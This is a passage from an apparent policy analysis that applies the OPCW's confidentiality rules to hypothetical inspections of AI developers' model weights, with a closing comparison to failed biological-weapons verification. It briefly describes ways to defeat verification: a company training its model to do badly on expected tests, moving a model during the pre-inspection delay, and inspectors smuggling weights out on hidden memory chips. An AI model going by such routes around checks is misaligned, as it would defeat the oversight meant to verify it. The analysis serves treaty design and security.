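Under paragraph 1 of the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job. Paragraph 8 applies the same limit to each inspector, and inspectors may not record information they happen to learn that is unrelated to the treaty. Under paragraph 2(g), inspectors must minimize the confidential information they remove from a site.

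These limits give a chemical plant some protection because inspectors need to know only whether it makes Schedule 1 chemicals and whether its stocks are accounted for. They seldom need the recipe for a catalyst to find out either, so a company has good grounds for withholding it. Government representatives sit in on staff interviews and can object to a question as irrelevant. If the inspection team's leader insists, the team puts the question in writing, and it may record any refusal to answer in its report.

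Deciding what information inspectors need is harder at an AI developer. Suppose a treaty banned models that could help someone make a biological weapon. An inspector could argue that the training data, the training method and the company's own safety tests all bear on whether a model can do that. Baker and colleagues conclude that, whatever the exact rule, much of the work would be identifying the models, data and code that a company used and then testing them. The models, data and code are also the company's main secrets. If a treaty limited inspectors to the information they needed without specifying it, the two sides could end up arguing over every request, so governments would have to agree in advance on a list of facts and tests.

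The limit on removal should work better for weights than for a chemical process, because a treaty can express it as a number. Suppose each inspection team may take away 100 megabytes. That is enough for about 33,000 pages of text, far more than an inspection report needs. But for the eight-bit version of Mistral Large 4,

1.05 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁸ bytes per inspection = 10,500 inspections

so it would take 10,500 visits to carry off the whole file. The same allowance could hold every temperature and pressure in a chemical plant, or all the code in a developer's training system. A limit in bytes would protect the weights but not the company's algorithmic secrets.

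### Keeping documents at the site

Under paragraph 2(e), photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need for only one facility may stay there under lock and key. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* adds that at some sites the Technical Secretariat may leave a sealed container of these documents for its next visit.

Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes a draft that negotiators considered, with four classes of information. Inspectors could never take information in the fourth class off the premises. The final annex allows documents to stay at the site but does not require it.

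An AI treaty could forbid inspectors to take weights off site. Such a rule would work well for a piping diagram, because inspectors need it mainly when they are standing beside the pipes. It would work even better for weights, because inspectors can examine a model on the computers where it already runs.

Keeping a copy of the weights on a drive in a sealed container between visits would be riskier. Inspectors might want one so they could check at the next visit whether the company had changed the weights. But it would be an extra copy that could be stolen, and nobody might notice until the inspectors came back. A short digital fingerprint of the file would be safer to store.

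### Facility agreements

A facility agreement settles the details of inspections at one site. Under paragraph 16 of the Confidentiality Annex, it must specify the areas open to inspectors and how they store confidential information on site. It also covers sampling, access to records and the use of instruments. According to Greco, the chemical industry strongly supported these agreements because they could take account of each plant's secrets. Sweden wanted to move away from them, partly because of the cost. It also pointed out that without them, the Technical Secretariat would not need to store so much detail about each plant.

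The Swedish point matters even more for AI. An agreement describing how a data centre protects its weights would be very useful to someone planning to steal them, so the inspectorate would have to guard it closely or leave it at the site.

Data centres also change faster than chemical plants. A reactor may run for decades, but Mistral planned a major update to its model within two months of the first preview. An agreement about a particular model would soon be out of date, so it would be more practical to specify the rooms inspectors can enter, the connections they can use and the tests they can run on whichever model is there.

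A facility agreement would need careful wording because it also applies in a challenge inspection. Under paragraph 51 of Part X, inspectors then have unimpeded access within the boundaries the agreement sets. If a company granted free access to a server hall full of old models and later moved its newest model there, it might have given up its right to negotiate access. The U.S. government reads "boundaries" as including legal and other non-physical limits. On that reading, an agreement could let inspectors into the hall but cap the amount of data they take out.

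### Refusing an inspector

The OPCW sends each State Party a list of proposed inspectors, and the state has 30 days after acknowledging it to reject anyone on it, without giving a reason. The state can also object later, but the objection takes 30 days to take effect. Once the state is notified of an inspection, it cannot try to remove anyone from that team.

A government's right to reject individual inspectors can keep a chemist with close ties to a rival out of a plant, if the company persuades its government to object. This right would be more valuable for weights, because one dishonest inspector could do far more damage and a government is better placed than a company to recognise a foreign agent. But the government could not use it to keep a spy off the team if its intelligence service identified the spy only after notice of a challenge inspection had arrived.

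Governments could also refuse too many inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the OPCW's Director-General to refer the matter to the Executive Council, its governing committee, if refusals leave too few. A shortage of AI specialists could develop quickly. If the United States rejected everyone who had worked for a Chinese developer, and China did the same to people from American companies, few of the remaining inspectors would have experience with the most advanced models.

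Other arms control treaties have set different rules for rejecting inspectors. Greco reports that any party to the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe could remove any name from another party's list of inspectors. Under the INF treaty, a US-Soviet missile agreement, a party had to give a precise reason to remove most kinds of inspector. An AI treaty that required reasons would lose fewer specialist inspectors, but a government might have to reveal how it knew that someone was a spy.

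### Managed access

Paragraph 48 of Part X gives examples of what a state may do to protect secrets in a challenge inspection. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit sample analysis, let inspectors choose only some of the buildings to inspect, or admit just one inspector to a sensitive area. The UK government offers companies most of the same options in routine inspections.

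Removing papers would work at an AI developer, where staff could clear away training plans and wipe whiteboards before a visit. Admitting one inspector at a time would work too, since one person is easier to watch than a group.

A cover over a server would do little to protect the weights, because nobody can read them by looking at the machine. It would hide the type and number of chips, but inspectors may need that information.

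Logging off computers prevents copying and still leaves inspectors plenty to examine in a chemical plant. They can walk past the reactor, ask for a sample and go through the purchase records. In a data centre, they would have little to examine besides rows of metal cabinets.

Limiting inspectors to a random sample of servers would still work for violations that involve many servers. Suppose a data centre has 500 servers and the inspectors pick 30 at random. If a forbidden training run uses 50 servers, the inspectors have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If a forbidden model runs on a single server, the chance is only 6 per cent. In both cases, they would still have to find out what the chosen servers were doing.

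A state that covers an object during an inspection must make every reasonable effort to show that the object is not part of a violation. For example, it might lift part of the cover or let the inspectors look in from a doorway. That view could show them that a shed contains no reactor, but not which model a server runs.

The UK government also advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions. Weights would need protection on every visit, so an AI treaty would have to make managed access a normal part of inspections that companies could use without raising suspicion.

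### When the secret is what the treaty regulates

Paragraph 48 protects confidential information "not related to chemical weapons". A chemical company can usually separate its secrets from what inspectors need to check. If inspectors suspect that a pesticide plant is making nerve agent, they can test its products and waste for nerve agent without learning which catalyst it uses.

The same separation worked at some very sensitive military sites. During the treaty negotiations, Britain held four trial inspections at military facilities and let the inspectors choose at random what to see. According to Greco, Britain concluded that inspectors could do their job without exposing secrets, even at a site that stored nuclear weapons. The inspectors were looking for chemical weapons, so they did not need to know how a nuclear warhead worked.

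With AI, the treaty may regulate the same weights that the company wants to keep secret. If a treaty bans models with certain abilities, the weights are related to the possible violation, and a rule worded like paragraph 48 would not clearly protect them. If the company logged off the computers anyway, it would hide what the inspectors had come to check.

A state could also invoke two other CWC rules to protect its weights. Paragraph 13 of the Confidentiality Annex lets states take whatever measures they consider necessary to protect confidentiality, as long as they still demonstrate compliance. This permission is not limited to information that is irrelevant to the inspection. Paragraph 41 of Part X also allows measures to protect national security, though not to conceal a violation. But a state that relied on either rule to protect its weights would still have to show in some other way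 that the model was permitted.

Chemical inspectors can need secret information too. They use the quantities that a plant buys and sells, which are commercially sensitive, to work out the mass balance, and they ask for flow diagrams and operating procedures. But a company can often show them the relevant lines of a document and cover the rest. This wouldn't work for weights, because nobody can reliably pick out the ones that give a model a dangerous ability.

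The delay before inspectors enter a site is also more useful for hiding a model than for hiding a chemical weapons plant. In a challenge inspection, the state may wait up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country before letting it into the site. It would be difficult to remove every trace of a nerve agent from pipes and drains in that time, but a company could copy a model to another site in minutes and delete the original. The inspectors can record the vehicles that leave during this period, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does not let them search departing staff, who could carry out a drive in a pocket.

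The conflict is less severe if inspectors need to know only what a model does, not the values of its weights. CWC inspectors may not operate a plant's equipment and must ask the staff to do it. An employee of an AI company could likewise type in the inspectors' questions and show them the answers without giving them access to the weights. The inspectors would need some assurance that the answers came from the right model. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they need to identify a warhead without learning its design. Information barriers are one proposed solution.

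### Rules that do not require opening the model

Some AI rules would leave the weights irrelevant in the same way as a catalyst. A limit on computing power is one. Suppose a treaty requires permission for any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a company has 4,000 chips that can each do at most 2 × 10¹⁵ a second. Together they can do 8 × 10¹⁸ a second, so reaching the limit would take at least

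10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 12.5 million seconds

or about 145 days. If inspectors counted the chips and confirmed that the company had switched them on only 100 days earlier, they would know that no training run there had passed the limit. Electricity use would help them check the count. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, a company that declared 2,000 chips but drew 10 megawatts would have some explaining to do.

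Inspectors could also use a room's power supply to decide whether to ignore it. Under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, escorts could refuse to open a container less than two metres long, wide or high, because the treaty covered large items such as tanks. Similarly, a locked room with a 100-kilowatt supply could run only about 40 AI chips, far too few for a large training run. But it could hold thousands of copies of a finished model, so inspectors looking for a hidden copy could not ignore the room.

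Counting chips works best for small sites. A developer with 300,000 of the same chips could reach the limit in less than two days, and a count would not show whether it had spent that time training a forbidden model or serving customers. Baker and colleagues suggest asking companies to declare what their chips did, checking a sample of the declared work, and using power meters to check the declared total against the power used. They warn that companies could probably get around such equipment until researchers solve several technical problems.

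Even a reliable count would not show that a model was safe. Baker and colleagues point out that it takes a separate analysis to decide whether a technical limit addresses the danger that worried governments. A fixed limit would also become looser as training methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, after 16 months a company could stay under the limit and still train a model that would once have needed four times as much computing power.

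### Samples

In a routine inspection, the team analyses samples on site where possible, and the state can keep a portion of each. But under Part II, the team may send samples to outside laboratories if it considers this necessary. At least two laboratories then analyse them, and any unused material goes back to the Technical Secretariat. The UK government treats removing samples from the site as a last resort that needs its agreement.

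Paragraph 48 lets a state limit the analysis of a sample to checking for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. A full analysis might identify traces of the catalyst or an unusual impurity, so the limit makes it much less risky for the owner to hand over a few grams of its product.

Copying a sample of the weights would either reveal too little or risk leaking the model. A small sample of a well-mixed chemical represents the whole batch, but a thousandth of a weights file can't run, so it would reveal almost nothing about what the model can do. Testing would require the whole model. Sending it to two laboratories would create two more copies, and a laboratory that returned its copy could secretly keep another.

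Sampling the model's answers would be closer to the chemical procedure. An employee could ask the model 10,000 agreed questions while the inspectors watched. At 4 kilobytes each, the answers would fill 40 megabytes, well within the 100-megabyte allowance. If the answers were sensitive, the inspectors could take away only the scores.

The difficulty is deciding what to test for. A listed chemical has a fixed structure, and a suitable instrument can recognise it anywhere. There is no similar list of dangerous abilities with an agreed test for each. A model might fail a test but pass after someone rewords the questions, and a company that expected a test could train its model to do badly on it. A short, fixed list of tests would protect more secrets but be easier to cheat.

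### Equipment, papers and coded messages

Several rights that protect CWC inspectors from interference would be hazardous near weights. Under paragraph 27 of Part II, a state may not stop them from bringing approved equipment that the Technical Secretariat considers necessary. The U.S. government says this can include recording materials and office supplies. Paragraph 11 makes the equipment inviolable, subject to the treaty's other rules, and does the same for the inspectors' samples and papers. It also protects their hotel rooms and lets them send coded messages to headquarters. Under paragraph 44, they can send these messages with their own approved communications equipment throughout their stay.

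Inspectors need these rights because the state they are investigating might otherwise read their notes or tamper with their results. But a dishonest inspector could use the same rights to steal weights. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold the four-bit version of Mistral Large 4, and nobody could lawfully open a sealed envelope with the card inside. An inspector could also send the file over a satellite link, which would bypass the company's egress limit.

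Inspectors' communication rights are less of a problem for a chemical plant, mainly because its secrets are vulnerable anyway. An inspector who has memorised a reaction temperature can send it in a coded message, but could also remember it and disclose it after returning home.

Paragraph 29 gives the state some protection. Its officials can examine the equipment at the point of entry, with the inspectors present, and can turn away anything that does not match the approved description or lacks the right documents. They can also check what leaves.

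This check would catch an ordinary storage drive that was not on the approved list, but it might miss a memory chip hidden inside an approved laptop, because officials mainly check that the laptop is the right one. Taking the laptop apart would be more thorough, but the inspectors could then suspect tampering. The British practice of erasing hard drives before the inspectors leave has a similar weakness, because it works only if officials know about every device that can store data.

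For AI, judging equipment by how much it can store and send would make more sense. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe came closer to this, because it let states refuse equipment with capabilities inconsistent with the inspection. An AI treaty could forbid any device with more than 100 megabytes of storage, or require inspectors to use machines that stayed at the site. On-site machines would protect the weights better, but only if both sides could check the machines.

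Inspectors would not have to give up coded messages. Officials can measure the length of a message without being able to read it. If the 100-megabyte allowance covered everything sent during a 96-hour inspection, the average rate would be

(10⁸ bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 345,600 seconds ≈ 2,300 bits per second

which is slow, but enough for written reports. UK government guidance asks companies to provide a fax line for the inspectors' daily reports to headquarters, so chemical inspectors seem to manage with very little.

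The CWC already restricts equipment where its drafters saw a risk of smuggling. The state that requests a challenge inspection may send an observer, who has most of the inspectors' privileges, but whose samples and equipment are not inviolable. The U.S. government says this is to stop observers from using their immunity to carry unauthorised items in or out. For similar reasons, inspectors must ask the inspected state's or the site's staff to take photographs for them. An AI treaty could apply the same restrictions to anyone who comes near the weights.

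A challenge inspection can also give the state more control over equipment than a routine one. Under the American interpretation, inspectors must negotiate sampling, photographs and the use of equipment inside the site, unless a facility agreement already covers them. The United States had its own military and commercial secrets to protect, and no challenge inspection had tested this interpretation when the British guidance was written. Still, negotiating the use of equipment would probably suit an AI developer better than the routine rules, provided the company could not use the negotiations to block every useful test.

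### Which rules carry over

The table shows how each rule would apply to an AI developer's weights.

| CWC rule | Result for weights | What an AI treaty would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for necessary information | Needs change | An agreed list of facts and tests |
| Remove as little as possible | Carries over | A limit in bytes |
| Keep documents at the site | Carries over | A ban on removing weights |
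| Facility agreements | Need change | Terms for rooms, connections and tests, whichever model is present |
| Refuse inspectors in advance | Carries over | Enough specialists, and a faster way to remove a suspected spy |
| Remove papers, admit one inspector at a time | Carries over | Little change |
| Cover equipment and log off computers | Works for some limits on computing power, fails for limits on a model's abilities | Another way to test the model |
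| Choose servers or buildings at random | Works for large training runs, fails for a single hidden copy | A way to tell what the chosen servers are doing |
| Limit sample analysis to listed chemicals | Needs change | Agreed tests of the model's answers |
| Send samples to outside laboratories | Fails | Testing at the site |
| Inviolable equipment, samples and papers | Fails | Limits on storage, and machines that both sides can check |
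| Coded messages to headquarters | Needs change | A cap on their total size |
| Host's right to inspect equipment | Needs change | Checks of what a device can store and send |

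## What can confidentiality rules do after a leak?

Even careful inspectors take some confidential information back to The Hague, such as samples and the inspection report, and governments send more in their yearly declarations. The Confidentiality Annex therefore also governs who may see this information and what happens if someone discloses it. An AI inspectorate would need similar rules even if it never held any weights, because it would hold test results, details of data-centre security and perhaps notes on how companies train their models.

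### Three levels of secrecy

The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels according to how much damage a disclosure could do to a country, a company, a person or the treaty, and how much advantage it could give someone else.

| Level | Effect of a disclosure | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be "prejudicial" to someone's interests or to the treaty | Routine correspondence, general reports on inspections |
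| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements, general information about production processes |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples, process flow diagrams, process parameters, lists of customers |

The country that supplies the information chooses its classification level, so a company that wants a higher one has to persuade its government. An inspector who sees something sensitive on site that nobody has classified must treat it as Highly Protected. A classification lasts indefinitely unless the country sets an end date or later agrees to lift it.

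Weights would belong in the top level, but so does a chemical company's list of customers. The Policy has no higher level for a secret whose loss could cost a company $1 billion or help criminals attack a hospital. It usually puts facility agreements in the middle level, which would be too low for one that described how a data centre guards its weights.

States Parties are entitled to see each other's declarations, even those classified at the top level, Highly Protected, and should guard them at least as well as their own comparable secrets. Under an AI treaty, one of those governments might want its own developers to catch up with a company described in another's declaration. Companies would be safer declaring how many chips they have than how they train their models.

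### Who may see a secret

Under the need-to-know principle, OPCW staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work, regardless of seniority. Each job description sets out what the employee may see, and access to Highly Protected information also requires written permission in each case. The OPCW must notify a country at least 30 days before it lets an employee see confidential information about sites there. As far as possible, it stores this information under codes that hide which site each file describes.

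The OPCW's staff must record who opens a confidential file and when. An employee who wants to copy a Highly Protected document normally needs a senior colleague's consent and must number each copy. Staff may not discuss confidential matters anywhere they cannot be sure of privacy, which would help against the overheard phone calls that worried RAND's experts.

Most of these rules suit computer files well. A computer can block anyone without permission from opening a file and can log every copy automatically. But the log covers only the OPCW's own system. If an inspector copied weights directly from a developer's servers, the OPCW would have no record of it, and nobody would log later copies made from it.

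A log is less useful when the secret is short enough to remember. It might show that 12 people had read a reaction temperature, which would narrow the list of suspects, but all 12 had permission to read it. Site codes would protect an AI developer less than a chemical company, because many plants make similar chemicals, but anyone in the field could guess who owned a site with 300,000 AI chips.

### From an allegation to a punishment

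Under the Policy, a disclosure can be a breach even if it was accidental and did no harm. Staff can also commit a "violation" by ignoring the handling rules in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if nothing is disclosed. A similar rule would be useful for weights. If an inspector took a forbidden storage drive into a data centre, the inspectorate could punish the inspector without proving that the drive had held a copy of the weights.

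If a developer suspected that an inspector had copied its weights, and the CWC's procedure applied, it would probably go to its government first, because the Director-General must investigate any breach that a State Party alleges. A company's complaint doesn't oblige him to investigate, though he must also act if he sees enough evidence of a violation himself. The government's letter should, if possible, state what leaked, when and where, and what damage it may do, but the developer may not know any of this.

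The Director-General, or a senior official he appoints, first checks whether the evidence, if true, could support a finding. If it could, he informs the Executive Council. Investigators then collect documents, interview staff and may consult the company, but they cannot coerce anyone. In the meantime, the Director-General can suspend the inspector, stop their pay or cut off their access to files.

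He can also ask a government for help if a person or company in its territory seems to be involved, though he may need the Executive Council's approval. This would be the best chance of recovering stolen weights, because the police might seize the drive before anyone copied it if they acted quickly.

At the end of the investigation, the Director-General reports whether a breach occurred and how serious it was. He considers whether it was deliberate, which obligations the person broke, how much damage it did and what anyone gained from it. If the investigation takes more than three months, he should issue a progress report.

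The OPCW's Director-General must discipline a serving inspector who committed a breach. Someone who has left can face a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again and the loss of financial entitlements, such as those from its Provident Fund, a staff savings scheme. These penalties matter to inspectors who value their jobs, but would hardly deter one who expected to get rich from the theft or who worked for a foreign intelligence service.

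If the developer's government is not satisfied, it can take the dispute to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality. A company cannot bring a case itself. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has a seat, appoints the commission's 20 members, four from each of five regions. The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two States Parties in a dispute can agree to accept a binding decision, but a government that had stolen another country's weights would have little reason to agree.

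### The Douma leak

The OPCW followed this procedure after a 2019 leak concerning its inquiry into an alleged chemical attack at Douma, Syria, in April 2018. No company's secrets were at stake, but the investigators faced problems that would also arise with stolen weights.

In May 2019 a website published an inspector's assessment of two cylinders from Douma. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), the inspector had sent drafts to university professors from a personal email account and given them a USB drive. He claimed the drive held only public material, but a forensic analysis found documents and images that were classified as Highly Protected at the time. The OPCW also concluded that a second former inspector had discussed Highly Protected information with staff who did not need to know it.

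Investigators from outside the organisation interviewed 29 people. Both former inspectors refused to cooperate, and the first would not say who he had shared his assessment with. The investigators could not find out who had sent the assessment to the website. In February 2020, nearly nine months after the leak, the OPCW published its findings. It called the breaches deliberate and serious, and announced extra compulsory training, yearly written confirmations from staff and a review of its rules.

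The OPCW also censured one of the two, Brendan Whelan, who appealed to the International Labour Organisation's tribunal, which rules on employment disputes at international bodies. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), the judges agreed that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had originally sought. They did not rule on whether his claims about Douma were true. Whelan (2026) writes that the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction, after six years of legal proceedings.

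An AI developer might similarly wait nine months and learn only that nobody could trace the leak. If the value of exclusive access to the model halved every four months, as in the earlier example, nearly four-fifths of it would be gone by then even without a leak. Investigators in the Douma case could do a forensic analysis because they had access to the USB drive, but a foreign government that had received stolen weights would not hand over its copy.

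### Immunity and the courts

OPCW staff have immunity from prosecution for what they do in their work, and may keep it for those acts after they leave. Under paragraph 20 of the Confidentiality Annex, the Director-General may waive this immunity for a serious breach. The OPCW's Policy adds two conditions: the Director-General must know who was responsible, and the breach must have caused damage. The Director-General could not meet the first condition if nobody could identify the source of the leak. The second could be hard to meet if a developer knew that an inspector had copied its weights but could not show that anyone had used them.

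A waiver of immunity only removes an obstacle to prosecution. Some country must also have jurisdiction and be willing to bring a case. If an inspector from one country copies weights in another and sells them in a third, all three might claim jurisdiction, or none might be willing to prosecute.

The experts who drafted the Policy left overlapping jurisdiction for further study, according to the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995). The current Policy still leaves States Parties to settle jurisdiction case by case. They must support the Director-General only "to the extent possible". A government that had sent the inspector to steal the weights would be unlikely to prosecute.

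The threat of prison could still deter an inspector who was acting for money, particularly one who hoped to live and work in the developer's country. It would be a much stronger deterrent than a written censure.

### Who pays for the loss

Under paragraph 22 of the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. If the Director-General waived an inspector's immunity, the company might be able to sue the inspector, but it would recover very little. An inspector who handed over an entire salary of $130,000 a year would need about 7,700 years to pay $1 billion. Even paying the $5.25 million loss in the earlier example of a bulk chemical process would take about 40 years.

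The treaty's drafters knew about this gap. The experts discussed compensation in 1995 but asked for more study because no government had made a further proposal. They also noted that credible sanctions were important. The OPCW's 2017 Policy still had no compensation scheme, although it lets the organisation and States Parties make separate agreements on compensation.

Chemical companies have worked under this rule since 1997. They may tolerate it because a single inspector could rarely cause a ruinous loss. An AI developer whose business depends on one or two models would be taking a bigger risk. Compensation could replace the developer's lost sales, but it would not restore a country's lead or help the victims of a cyberattack.

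### How long inspectors must keep quiet

Under paragraph 9, each employee of the Technical Secretariat signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW's *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015) contains the agreement's standard text. The treaty's own ban on disclosure has no time limit. Under paragraph 7, OPCW inspectors may not disclose confidential information to unauthorised people even after they leave the organisation.

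After five years, an inspector would still have a duty to keep the secret, but that duty might be harder to enforce. The Policy mentions the signed agreement as a possible basis for legal action, and the agreement would probably have expired by then.

This matters little for weights, because five years is longer than most models' commercial life. At the same rate, a model's exclusivity value would halve 15 times in five years:

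$1 billion × (½)¹⁵ ≈ $31,000

Even if it halved only every seven months, about $2.6 million would be left.

Five years is more likely to be too short for a chemical process. Sherwin-Williams, for example, promised DuPont 15 years of confidentiality. Some algorithmic secrets could also stay valuable after the agreement expires. Developers still use the transformer, which researchers published in 2017, and a company that had kept it secret would have wanted more than five years of protection.

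### Inspectors' next jobs

Inspectors' later employment is a more serious weakness. At the salaries Andersson Sundén and colleagues quote, an inspector earning $130,000 a year could make roughly 4 to 23 times as much by becoming a senior engineer at a leading AI developer. They also point out that the OPCW limits its staff to seven years and already loses experienced people as a result. With the same limit, an AI inspectorate of 100 people would lose about 14 a year, many of whom would know how several companies train their models.

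A former inspector could pass on a secret without meaning to. An inspector who has watched one company abandon a training method after months of failure will naturally avoid that method when working as an engineer at another company. A court would find it very hard to separate this knowledge from the engineer's ordinary experience.

Weights cannot leak in this way, but a job could still be a reward for stealing them. A later salary of $2 million would raise less suspicion than a cash payment of that size to an inspector, because the salary would look normal for the industry.

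Chemical inspectors probably face less temptation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that arms control bodies recruit from fields with limited private-sector alternatives. Still, a chemist could take a process condition to a new employer, and the annex does not stop inspectors from joining a competitor of a company they inspected.

### Possible repairs

An AI treaty could make governments pay for confidentiality breaches. Of the possible remedies, such a state guarantee has the clearest basis in the OPCW's Policy, because States Parties can already arrange compensation by separate agreement. The Policy also makes a state responsible for any observer it sends to a challenge inspection, and requires that state to have effective penalties ready in case the observer breaches confidentiality. The schemes below are untested and go beyond the CWC's rules.

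If 193 states shared a loss of $1 billion equally, each would pay about $5.2 million. They would first have to agree that an inspector was responsible and agree on the model's value. They could instead charge the whole amount to the country that nominated the inspector, which would give it a good reason to choose honest people. But a government that badly wanted the model might be willing to pay $1 billion for it.

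A developer could also buy insurance. If the risk of theft were 1 in 1,000 per inspection, an insurer would have to charge at least $1 million per inspection to break even on $1 billion of cover. It would probably charge much more, because nobody knows the real risk. It would also want proof that an inspector had taken the weights before paying, and the developer might be unable to rule out a hacker or one of its own employees. Insurance against theft by anyone would avoid that dispute but cost more. An insurer could require better security before covering a developer, which might do more good than the payout.

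A bond, meaning money that someone forfeits for breaking a promise, would give inspectors more to lose. No inspector could put up $1 billion, but the inspectorate could set aside, say, $150,000 a year for each inspector on top of salary. After seven years this would come to $1.05 million, which the inspector would receive five years after leaving if no one had discovered a breach. The OPCW's power to withhold financial entitlements is a weak version of the same idea. The extra pay would also help with recruitment, but it would not deter an inspector whose own government had promised to replace the money.

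The treaty could forbid inspectors to work for an AI developer for a year or two after they leave the inspectorate. Their knowledge of training methods would then be partly out of date by the time they joined one, and it would be harder to disguise a bribe as a salary. Few good engineers would accept such a ban without pay. Paying $500,000 to each of the 14 people who leave every year, for a one-year ban, would cost the inspectorate $7 million a year.

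A contract might not be enough to enforce the ban. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Governments would probably have to put the ban in the treaty and in their own laws. The inspectorate could also drop the seven-year limit so that fewer people leave, although this would let a spy stay longer too.

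## How can a secret be checked when one copy gives it away?

Governments faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they tried to negotiate inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The treaty has banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors, partly because drug companies feared that a visitor might smuggle out a valuable microbe.

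### Production strains

A production strain is a microbe that a company has bred or engineered to make a product such as insulin. In good conditions the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, so in ten hours one cell could become

2³⁰ ≈ 1 billion cells

Cells are as easy to multiply as model weights are to copy, but a strain is much easier to steal because an inspector could carry it out on a sleeve, even by accident.

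Muth valued Lilly's insulin bacterium at more than $1 billion, which shows how much companies thought they could lose. A November 1999 bill in the US Congress said that one strain "can represent a large proportion of a company's investment" and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars, according to Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*.

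Companies also worried about false alarms. MIT Technology Review explained that soil where cattle graze often contains anthrax spores, and a worker could bring some into a vaccine plant on a shoe. A sensitive test might then find anthrax in a factory that had never worked with it, and the company's reputation could suffer before anyone explained the result.

Klotz and colleagues published their paper in August 2000. Some of them came from PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, and the others from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which wanted strong inspections. Both groups supported yearly declarations, investigations of suspected violations, and managed access during every visit. They wanted the site's manager, rather than the government, to decide what inspectors could see, and companies to be able to comment on proposed inspectors.

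FAS thought it was essential to visit sites that nobody suspected, while the chemical industry thought the risk to its secrets and reputation outweighed any benefit. AI developers could make the same objection to routine inspections, and they would have more reason to if inspectors came every month.

### Why the biological protocol failed

The chairman of the negotiations, Tibor Tóth, released a 210-page draft protocol in March 2001. *The Expansion of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Paris, 2002) says the draft would have created an organisation similar to the OPCW. Inspectors could have made random visits to declared sites with 14 days' notice. No country would have received more than seven visits a year, and no site more than three in five years.

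The new organisation could have made 120 visits of all kinds a year. In 1998, Dando estimated in *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* that countries would declare between 1,600 and 3,200 sites. At that rate, the average site would have received a visit every 13 to 27 years.

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced on 25 July 2001 that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes. Paris lists several reasons besides trade secrets. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks and did not want to expose it. It also expected visits to have "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at a site with something to hide. Other countries were arguing over export controls, which limit trade in microbes and equipment.

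Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) also mentions these political disputes, but adds that the technology made them harder to resolve. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so inspectors have to look closely at legitimate work, and AI chips pose the same problem.

Some specialists thought the industry was exaggerating the danger. Dando pointed out that the negotiators were designing the declaration forms to avoid confidential information, and he expected no significant extra burden on companies that already faced strict regulation.

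CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004) presents an inspection plan by 14 specialists, most with long careers in drug and biotechnology companies, who agreed that inspections could work and doubted that they had to expose secrets. Over five days, inspectors would cross-check many kinds of records and look for anything that made no scientific or commercial sense. Companies could black out confidential details unrelated to the treaty. The only sample inspectors would take automatically was one of the final product.

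A purified drug contains no living strain, so a company could hand over a sample without giving away the means of making more. An AI developer could similarly share a sample of its model's answers without handing over the weights, although enough answers can help someone imitate the model by distillation.

No government settled the argument with a proper trial. A 1999 US law required a thorough assessment of what inspections could do, but CSIS reported five years later that the executive branch had not carried it out.

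### Showers and cut-up DNA

MIT Technology Review described several ways to keep microbes inside a plant. Inspectors would change into disposable coveralls, masks and overshoes, which the site would destroy afterwards, and would shower before leaving. Escorts would stop them from touching the equipment, and the company could demand the removal of anyone it caught taking an unauthorised sample.

Inspectors still needed some way to identify the microbes in a tank. An FAS working group proposed that the company's staff treat each sample before the inspectors tested it. The staff would first heat the sample to kill the microbes so that nobody could grow them. Then they would add a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. This was meant to break up the company's engineered sequences but leave enough DNA intact to identify a dangerous microbe.

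Suppose the enzyme looks for a sequence of six letters. DNA has four letters, so by chance the sequence turns up about once in every

4⁶ = 4,096 letters

A test for a 200-letter stretch typical of anthrax would find it uncut about 95 per cent of the time. A 20,000-letter stretch that the company had engineered would usually be cut into about six pieces.

The proposal still needed testing in 1998, and it would probably offer less protection now. Reading DNA has become much cheaper since then, so someone who kept the pieces might work out their original order. The working group wanted the enzyme to cut the DNA only partially, which would leave overlapping pieces and make the order easier to work out. It would be safer to keep the sample at the site and give inspectors only the result. The magazine also mentioned test chips that might become cheap enough to throw away after one use, so the inspectors'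 instruments would not leave the plant either.

Cutting up a weights file would leave nothing useful to test, but an AI inspectorate could copy the other half of the idea by keeping the weights and the testing instrument on site and letting inspectors take away only the result.

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear specialists have worked on this approach for decades. Inspectors who oversee the destruction of warheads need to know that each one is real, because a country could hand over a dummy and keep the weapon. The radiation from a warhead can show that it contains plutonium, but a full measurement would also reveal details of the design.

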